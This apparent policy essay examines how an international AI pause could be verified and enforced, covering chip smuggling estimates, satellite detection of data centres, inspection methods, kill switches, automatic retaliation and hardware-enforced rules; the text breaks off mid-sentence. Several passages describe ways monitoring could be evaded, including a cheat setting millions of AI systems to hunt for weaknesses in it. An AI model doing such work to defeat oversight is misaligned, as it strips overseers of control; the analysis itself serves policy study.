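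Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and smuggling that nobody had noticed gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sold and added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a seller, which gave about 700,000. Two earlier estimates were lower, though both had wide ranges that overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS put the total for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

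These numbers make the AI Futures Project's estimate look too low, since 3% is more than twice the top of its range. If smuggling continued at that share until 2029, China would have about six million hidden chips. A secret project using all of them would need four to seven years, by the same calculation as in the table.

But Chinese companies presumably use most smuggled chips for ordinary business, and under a deal the Chinese government could declare them like any others instead of hiding them. Export controls are also harder to enforce than a deal would be, because only one side wants them to work, and selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China. Under a pause, each government would at least have to appear to cooperate, and both would have inspectors at the chip factories.

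The smuggling record is more worrying as evidence that the United States doesn't know how many chips China has. Inspectors need an independent estimate of that number to judge whether China has declared all its chips. Epoch AI's interval spans 1.3 million H100 equivalents, almost as many as the AI Futures Project's median for the secret project. Classified intelligence may narrow the interval, but inspectors could easily still miss a false declaration.

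Epoch AI is also unsure how much smuggling is detected. It assumes a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects detection to be easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. This would help the parties to a pause only if the earlier deals came to light before the secret project finished.

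### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors have to make sure that the chips they know about do nothing forbidden, that new chips reach monitored sites, and that no large stock of old chips remains unknown. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well existing proposals would do each of these jobs if the compute needed for a violation kept falling. They expect efforts to find unknown chips to fail first, and note that most proposals focus less on this than on monitoring known chips.

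New chips are the easiest to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

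Old chips are harder to find because they are already scattered around the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, and a public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Governments could learn much more from sales records and their own intelligence agencies.

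Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but they might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and notes that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about 6.5 times as much computing after four years, so the sites that satellites might miss would become more powerful over time.

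The secret project that the AI Futures Project has in mind would use 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would draw nearly 2,000 megawatts on chips as efficient as the H100. Six years of improvement in chip efficiency would cut this to a little over 100 megawatts, still ten times the smallest power draw that satellites can reliably detect. But a satellite picture can't show what the computers inside a building are doing, so someone would still have to inspect it.

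### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors can enter a declared data centre and, in the extreme case, turn off its power. It is harder to let the chips keep serving customers while making sure that nobody uses them for forbidden training. Kokotajlo doubts that monthly visits would be enough, because a company could do what it liked between visits and might persuade the auditors that dangerous work was harmless. Plan A requires continuously published logs, which would let rival companies and governments watch as well.

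Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They considered rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and found six largely independent approaches:

| Approach | What it does | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity for a confidential check | Serious unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
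| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work | Needs development, new sensors and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready |
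| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and already used in arms control |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Already in use |

Inspectors use the sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre could have done, based on the power it used. They compare this estimate with the total work its owner declared and ask about any difference. They also rerun samples of the declared work to check that it gives the reported results.

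Baker and colleagues think each approach could eventually verify compliance on its own. Methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get round those that rely on devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, suggests that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

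Using several detection methods helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each of the six missed half of all violations, together they would miss only 1.6%. A pause that began today would have to depend on the three that rely on people, which would together miss 12.5%. But those three are less independent than the others, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence makes whistleblowers rarer, interviews less honest and spies harder to recruit.

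### Monitoring research

Some of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents, so they could have been developed on a cluster too small to need declaring under MIRI's draft treaty. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inspectors would therefore have to check directly that researchers obey the draft's limits on research.

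Scher lists 28 ways to do this, some of them not yet practical and some perhaps undesirable. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Companies would be the easiest to watch, because inspectors know where they are. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and tell the inspectors only whether it broke the rules. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

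To find secret projects, Scher first suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, or search buildings and computers with a warrant from an international judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Scher also suggests lie detectors. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable. Even weak evidence from the tests could help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

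Making the research illegal would probably stop most of it, even without perfect monitoring, because most companies would comply and investors would take their money elsewhere. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years of research at 10% would bring as much progress as one ordinary year, which at MIRI's rate means a threefold gain in efficiency. If a government ran the remaining research, it could move towards a breakout faster than this average, because it could concentrate its effort on the most useful methods.

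Inspectors could watch the few people who have the skills for this research, but AI systems may soon do most of it. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But monitoring an AI system around the clock raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a scientist.

### Why states resist inspection

Better inspections can be a reason not to sign an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an arms control agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers either side's security. Often, they argued, no level of inspection does both. They found evidence of this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the two world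 wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

An AI pause could easily have the same problem. Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may learn how its owner's best models work, or what the armed forces use them for. They would also learn where the data centres are, which would help a country that later wanted to attack them. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that more checking may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts that opponents of the deal at home can use to demand more checking.

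Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods, so inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. Under MIRI's draft, secret training methods would be less useful to a party that complied but still valuable to one that planned to cheat.

Devices could ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe if they reported only whether a data centre had broken the rules. A government that would never admit its rival's engineers might accept a sealed box that sent the rival a yes or no. But such devices are the least ready part of verification. Inspectors and spies are available now, but they are much more likely to learn things unrelated to the pause.

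### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons, came into force in March 1975. It had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the treaty, but after signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees.

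Western governments had one strong clue fairly early. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then went to the city and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

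The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the treaty banning such weapons had been in force for more than 14 years. If spies and informants had had a 20% chance of exposing the programme each year, it would have had only a 4% chance of staying hidden for 14 years, compared with 49% if the yearly chance had been 5%. The yearly chance was therefore probably closer to 5%, but a single case can't settle the matter, especially one that is famous because the cheating went on for so long. In the table of secret AI projects, 14 years would be long enough for a project with 1.5 million chips to finish if ten times the compute made research 3.2 times as fast.

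The Soviet case is especially discouraging about whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 14 years before its first senior scientist defected, the rate was one such defection per 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with a thousand staff would be expected to run for 420 years before a senior scientist defected. This comparison is too pessimistic, because many of the Soviet staff did not know the purpose of their work, almost none could leave the country, and nobody had offered them a reward or a safe way to report it. But a government running a secret AI project could also stop its researchers from travelling.

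An AI pause with inspections would have two advantages over the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret AI project needs large numbers of chips that only a few factories can make, whereas a biological weapons programme could grow what it needed from a small sample. Inspectors could also enter a suspicious site. The convention's members had no right to do so, and they argued about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk from a distance for more than a decade.

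Inspections might also have changed what the Soviet side believed. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the organisation that ran much of the programme, later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited their former weapons sites and found that the work had stopped.

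## Whether a violation would be punished

A government thinking of breaking an AI pause will also consider what its rivals would do if they found out. Inspections deter it only if it expects its rivals to actually respond, and to do so effectively and in time. In 1980 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but the Soviet Union suffered very little for being caught and continued its germ weapons programme through the decade.

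Small doubts on each point add up. In the earlier breakout example, a pause was worth 20, a successful breakout 200 and a failed one 0, so breaking the pause was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 10%. Suppose a secret project is sure to succeed unless someone stops it. Its rivals have a 95% chance of finding it in time, a 95% chance of deciding to act and a 95% chance of acting effectively. They then have an 86% chance of stopping it, which leaves the project a 14% chance of success, enough to make cheating worthwhile.

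The cheat would do better to comply if failure also carried a penalty of about 10, half the value of the pause. But if the cheat thought there was only a 50% chance that its rivals would decide to act, the penalty would have to be about 199, ten times the value of the pause.

### From resuming development to attack

The simplest response to a violation is to resume development too. The United States similarly left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. But resuming development restarts the race that the pause was meant to prevent. In the worked example with two racing countries, resuming in response was the better choice only for a government that thought catastrophe less than 8.5 times as bad as defeat. The governments most afraid of losing control of AI therefore can't credibly threaten to resume development.

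Sanctions don't restart the race, but they work slowly and leave the violator's data centres running. Cutting off its supply of new chips is more direct. The United Nations report on verification notes that states can physically withhold computing hardware, unlike data and algorithms, so they could tie enforcement to inspections. A cut-off would hurt a project that needs new chips for years, but not one that already has enough to finish in months. Rivals could go further and sabotage or bomb the project.

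The MIRI draft treaty covers most of these responses:

| Response | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Resuming development | Not among the permitted responses; a party that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters |
| Sanctions | The treaty's Executive Council can call for them |
| Taking away chips | The council can require a violator to give up hardware |
| Sabotage | Any party may act on "credible evidence", normally after milder measures |
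| Military attack | The same conditions as sabotage |

The formal procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies that party and the council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council orders an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough that parties will wait for a ruling before using force.

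But the council can order such an inspection only by consensus, and the United States and China are its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft gets around this by letting any party take "Protective Actions" on its own against anyone who is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

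The draft doesn't define credible evidence. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so good evidence of a forbidden training run or a hidden chip cluster would probably be enough. Refusing an inspection is not on the list of breaches that justify force, although other parties might treat a refusal as evidence of a breach that is on the list.

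Except in emergencies, a party should try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A party that uses force must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. That promise has the usual commitment problem, since a nuclear power whose data centres have just been destroyed may not feel bound by it.

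Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. They are weak evidence about the United States and China, because neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

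### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states could deter each other from building superintelligence even without a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

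*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from racing to dominate AI, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because frontier training needs huge, conspicuous facilities that any major rival could disable. It also argues that governments should deliberately strengthen this deterrent.

In one respect, MAIM's threat of sabotage is more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation under mutual assured destruction. Sabotaging a rival's project removes a danger to the country that does it, so that country has a reason to carry out its threat, whereas a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating.

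Critics doubt that a government would know when to act against a rival's project. Nobody can say in advance which training run or degree of automated research would lead to superintelligence, so there is no obvious line to enforce. A government might also prefer to believe that the project was harmless, because acting against it would risk a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance which projects are acceptable and which are destabilising, and to tell each other clearly how they would escalate.

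Rivals may not see the project either. AI companies have so far made little effort to hide their data centres, but a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to bury them, spread them out or put them next to hospitals. Under the proposal, states would let others inspect their data centres, with help from AI. The inspections would need the cooperation of the state they are meant to restrain.

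Covert sabotage might delay a violator's project by only a few months, since developers keep backups, and it may become harder as AI systems take over development work and check it for errors. Missiles would do more damage but could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose placing data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and trying milder steps first. They admit that the balance would need constant attention as technology changed.

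A pause treaty would help with the first two problems by setting a measurable limit and bringing in inspectors. The MIRI draft is in effect MAIM with agreed rules about when to use it. Neither removes the risk that a limited strike turns into a general war.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would make the strike easy to carry out. As Davidson describes it for Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either side caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres, and the other would do the same. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

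In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes kill switches held by the rival as one way to punish a violation, which would be quicker than bombing and kill nobody. Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches and data centres in third countries as ways to discourage withdrawal, but leave them out of their draft to keep its deterrence to a minimum.

In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees a political benefit in an arrangement where a few governments could each shut down the whole world's AI computing, but none could cut off its enemies while exempting itself. Kyle Corbitt, also quoted there, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put in Canada mainly because American forces could easily destroy them there.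 Mowshowitz thinks the host countries would agree if they earned enough.

Plan A depends on the threat of punishment more than MIRI's treaty does, because Plan A lets computing power grow so much that, by Davidson's estimates, an intelligence explosion could finish within days of the deal's collapse. He sees three challenges.

**Detecting the violation in time.** If inspectors need several days to confirm a violation, the intelligence explosion may already have finished. Even if it is only halfway through, the violator could copy its models and methods to a safe place just before losing its data centres, then start rebuilding with a decisive lead. It could also set millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but concedes that this is tricky because people who want to strengthen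 the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

A country planning to cheat could make its data centres harder to shut down or destroy in time by disabling the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, disrupting its rival's forces and flying in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres. Enforcement gets more complicated when a third power, such as Europe, catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach. China and Europe could instead break the deal together, and the United States couldn't stop them alone.

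Davidson worries most about whether a country would choose to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States doesn't attack Russia, knowing that Russia would strike back. But the same fear of retaliation would discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the pause, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own. If China raced instead, both countries would keep theirs.

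A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough chip monitoring would solve most of these problems. It would help with the first, but the victim would still have to decide whether to punish the violation.

### Why the victim might prefer to race

The worked example gives an idea of when a victim would go through with it. A defeat there costs 1, a catastrophe costs *C*, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% if both countries race and 15% if only one does. Let *K* be the harm that a country suffers by losing its own data centres, and assume that mutual destruction ends the danger. If the victim races, it can expect −0.25*C*. If it does nothing, it can expect −0.85 − 0.15*C*. It will destroy the data centres only if *K* is smaller than the expected loss from the better of those two options:

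| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Better alternative to destruction | Destroys if *K* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Race | 0.5 |
| 6 | Race | 1.5 |
| 10 | Do nothing | 2.35 |

A government that fears catastrophe is more willing to destroy a violator's data centres, though it is less willing to race. The threat works as long as both sides stay frightened but, as Davidson notes, presidents change and popular support for a pause may fade. A government that deliberated for a few days might also be too late to act.

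*K* could be enormous. A cheat with chip factories could soon replace destroyed data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon replace destroyed factories. Plan A would therefore also put factories and robots in zones that the rival could destroy. By the late 2030s, destroying those zones would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against putting factories and robots in such zones.

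China would also fare badly if both countries' active chips were destroyed. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's active computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States has ten times as many stored chips as China. After mutual destruction, China would fall from more than half of American computing power to a tenth. This makes China's threat less believable and might tempt an American president to find a pretext for triggering the destruction.

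### No radar for AI

On LessWrong, a critic of the AI Futures Project points out that nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable signal. Each side has radar stations that can detect missiles in flight, and knows that the other does too. An AI violation would give no such signal, so a government would have to ask experts, who are well known for disagreeing with each other, whether a violation had occurred.

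Without a clear signal, a government would also worry that its rival might destroy its data centres for some other reason. China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and that it would gain from crippling both economies. An unstable president might also order an attack. A leader who signed the deal would be accepting this definite danger to avoid a vaguer one from AI.

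The critic also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout at each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban.

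One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better scheme. The author added that, in the meantime, open research backed by the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on the present race. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about radar, which the critic spelled out only after this reply.

The parties could get a clearer signal by reacting to failures of monitoring instead of to dangerous research. Experts may disagree about whether a new training method is too risky, but they can agree that a data centre has stopped publishing its logs or that inspectors can't get in. But equipment also breaks by accident, so the response has to be mild enough that a false alarm does little harm, which rules out mutual destruction. Small breaches also need milder penalties, because nobody would believe a threat to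 wreck the world economy over one oversized training run. The MIRI draft does include smaller penalties, such as closer monitoring.

### Automatic retaliation

People may choose not to punish a violation, and Davidson's possible fix is to take that decision away from them. As the stock of chips grows, the parties could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without asking a human first. A potential cheat could then no longer hope that its victim would be too afraid to retaliate.

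The drawback is that a mistaken strike would also go ahead. If each side's system had a 1% chance per year of striking in error, there would be an 18% chance of at least one such strike in ten years. A third country or a terrorist group might also set off a system deliberately. And the parties would be trusting AI with a decision about war to enforce a pause they adopted because they didn't yet trust AI in general.

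An automatic response is easier to defend if it can be reversed. Chips that need a "continue" message could stop by themselves whenever monitoring failed, and start again once both governments were satisfied. A false alarm would then lead to the loss of a few days of computing rather than the destruction of data centres. People would still have to decide whether to destroy the data centres, but they would have more time. This works only if the violator hasn't already found a way to run the chips without the messages.

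### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments could go further and build the limits into the hardware, so that forbidden training doesn't run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", examine AI chips that each carry an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor can give outsiders proof of what the chip has been doing and can block certain work. If two blocs of countries don't trust each other's designs, each chip could carry one processor from each bloc and shut down whenever the processors' outputs differed.

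The parties could use these chips in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report how they are used. A state can break the limits at any time, but the others will soon know and can respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block prohibited uses, such as training a model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the parties, so a state can't suddenly leave. To escape the restrictions, it would have to find a flaw in the chips or make new ones without them.

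Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when such agreements would hold. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race is worth *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* the chance that the side that defects first would win a race that didn't. Neither side gains by defecting if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

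The table gives the highest *q* at which the agreement still holds. The last row uses the prize from the breakout example, where winning was worth ten times as much as the pause.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Agreement holds if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable, and conclude that an agreement could be stable unless the first defector had about a three-in-four chance of winning. But the result depends heavily on *W*. Even if the other side responds at once, the first defector presumably has about a 50% chance of winning an even race, so the agreement in the last row could not hold unless the risk of catastrophe were above 80%. Aarne and Petrie also admit that governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, which can make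 defection more tempting than the model suggests.

The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in *q*. If the chips only report, the victim can start racing as soon as it hears of the violation, so *q* stays close to 50%. If the chips enforce rules, a cheat that finds a flaw can free its own chips while everyone else's stay locked, and it could even refuse to sign the update that would release them. If this raised *q* from 60% to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08 instead of 0.81 with the figures in the first row, and the agreement would no longer hold. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, although it is easier to break.

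They make an exception for very fast breakouts. If a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage, reports would arrive too late, and only chips that blocked the work would help. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible. Davidson's estimates for the later years of Plan A come close to it, so rules built into chips might suit that plan better than a treaty like MIRI's, which is meant to keep breakouts slow.

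Such rules would also be hard to write. A chip can count operations, but whether a computation is harmful often depends on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips block the most dangerous kinds of training and having developers share test results for other powerful models. Governments would also have to track the older chips that lack the extra processor.

### North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

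North Korea tested how far states will go to punish a country that leaves an arms agreement. In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection after intelligence from its member states pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision three months later, but left for good in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

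More than 13 years passed between the demand for an inspection in North Korea and its first nuclear test, and its final withdrawal from the treaty was public, so neither detection nor lack of time was the main problem. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, even though North Korea was no longer a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences were not enough to make North Korea stop.

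The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. It held back largely because North Korea could have retaliated by shelling Seoul. Iraq and Iran had less power to retaliate, and other countries bombed both. This suggests penalties in a pause treaty would be most believable against weak states and least believable against the United States and China, which are the most likely to reach superintelligence.

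North Korea's few nuclear bombs did not let it dominate anyone, so its enemies could tolerate them. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence, or to kill everyone, would have much more reason to risk an attack. But it would have to be sure of the danger before the superintelligence existed, whereas by 2006 everyone had known for 61 years what a nuclear bomb could do.

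The MIRI draft tries to fix one weakness in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by requiring a state that withdraws to give up its large chip clusters and by keeping that state a lawful target if it then pursues superintelligence. This would settle a legal question, but the law was not what stopped the United States from attacking Yongbyon. North Korea did stop producing plutonium from 1994 to 2002, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors.

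## Terms that make staying in worth more than leaving

North Korea stopped producing plutonium in 1994 because other countries promised it fuel oil and two reactors in return. The oil arrived, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. In November 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. Within two months, North Korea had expelled nuclear inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal had prevented new plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea abandoned its restraint soon after the oil shipments ended.

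An AI pause could also reward its parties for complying. In the earlier breakout example, a pause that brought a government 1 a year was worth breaking if the chance of success was above 10%. If the pause brought 2 a year instead, the threshold would rise to 20%, which would deter breakouts as much as halving their chance of success. But this works only if a failed breakout would end the payments. If the government could fail and still collect everything it was due, even a tiny chance of success would be worth taking.

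### Sharing the benefits of permitted AI

*Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create. In its scenario, a dividend for citizens starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A leader would need a very good reason to risk losing that. But much of the money would come from a country's own data centres, which would keep working after a breach unless its rivals shut them down, so the dividend deters cheating only if the threat of punishment is believable.

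A proposal in Lawfare would have the United States and China run a joint laboratory called OpenSeek. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running it roughly equally. Neither country could easily build a private lead inside the laboratory, though either could leave with what its staff had learned.

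Members would have less to share under MIRI's treaty because it stops everyone from developing new capabilities. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if that fails.

Some rewards for staying in also make cheating easier. A data centre on a country's own soil shortens its breakout time, because its government could seize the building. Access to models that run abroad could bring much the same medical and economic help, and the supplier could cut off that access within minutes.

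### Relative power

Governments compare their gains with their rivals'. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. Over ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold. Both countries would be vastly richer, but China would have had good reason to leave the deal early on.

Two rival countries would both prefer a deal to a race if it gave each of them more control over the future than it could expect from racing. Suppose the United States has a 75% chance of winning an open race and China has 25%, but a quarter of races end in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either. By racing, the United States can expect 56% of the control over the future (0.75 × 0.75) and China 19%. An equal split would more than double China's share but leave the United States six points worse off. A country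 that is behind therefore gains from an enforced tie even if it has little fear of AI, but the leader gains only if it thinks catastrophe is fairly likely. In this example, the United States would accept a tie only if it put the chance of catastrophe above a third.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this could prevent a deal altogether. Plan A attracts China by offering it algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The example leaves room for compromise, because the United States could keep anything from 56% to 81%. But a compromise is easier to arrange for chips than for knowledge, because the parties can divide chips in any ratio, while a rival that has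 read an algorithm has all of it.

Many Americans would resist even a compromise. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up the American lead. Anthropic has called for a globally coordinated way to pause, but it also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and expects the rule of law to make Americans comply. If they are right, China would have much less interest in signing a treaty with good inspections.

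China may also not think it is behind. A critic of the AI Futures Project puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, among other things. A confident, rising power might see no need for one of the most invasive deals in history. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Plan A author replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. This is true, but there could be a period when both countries expect to win. If each government in the example thought it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56%, and no division could satisfy both.

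Plan A lets China nearly catch up in computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that if the deal then failed with all the data centres intact, China would be much more likely to win the resulting race than it is now. Destroying the data centres on both sides would restore the old American advantage in chips, but China would still know the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, and its industrial strength might let it rebuild faster. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still supports the basic plan because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

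He would like a version that did more to preserve today's balance. US policymakers would accept that version more readily, but it would give China less reason to sign.

### Publishing research

If companies had to publish their research, a breakthrough would give them a much shorter lead over competitors. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, argues that this would weaken the profit motive for making AI more capable, but also for safety research, since competitors could copy that too. It suggests large subsidies for safety research, or temporarily letting a company that invents a safety technique deploy more capable models.

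Publishing training code would also make violations easier to spot. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it is hard to assess a company from outside. METR had to justify every question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. If everyone could read the code, researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out a breach as it happened. The researcher accepts that this would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead.

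Secret projects could use the published research too. The Plan A author's rough estimates compare three policies:

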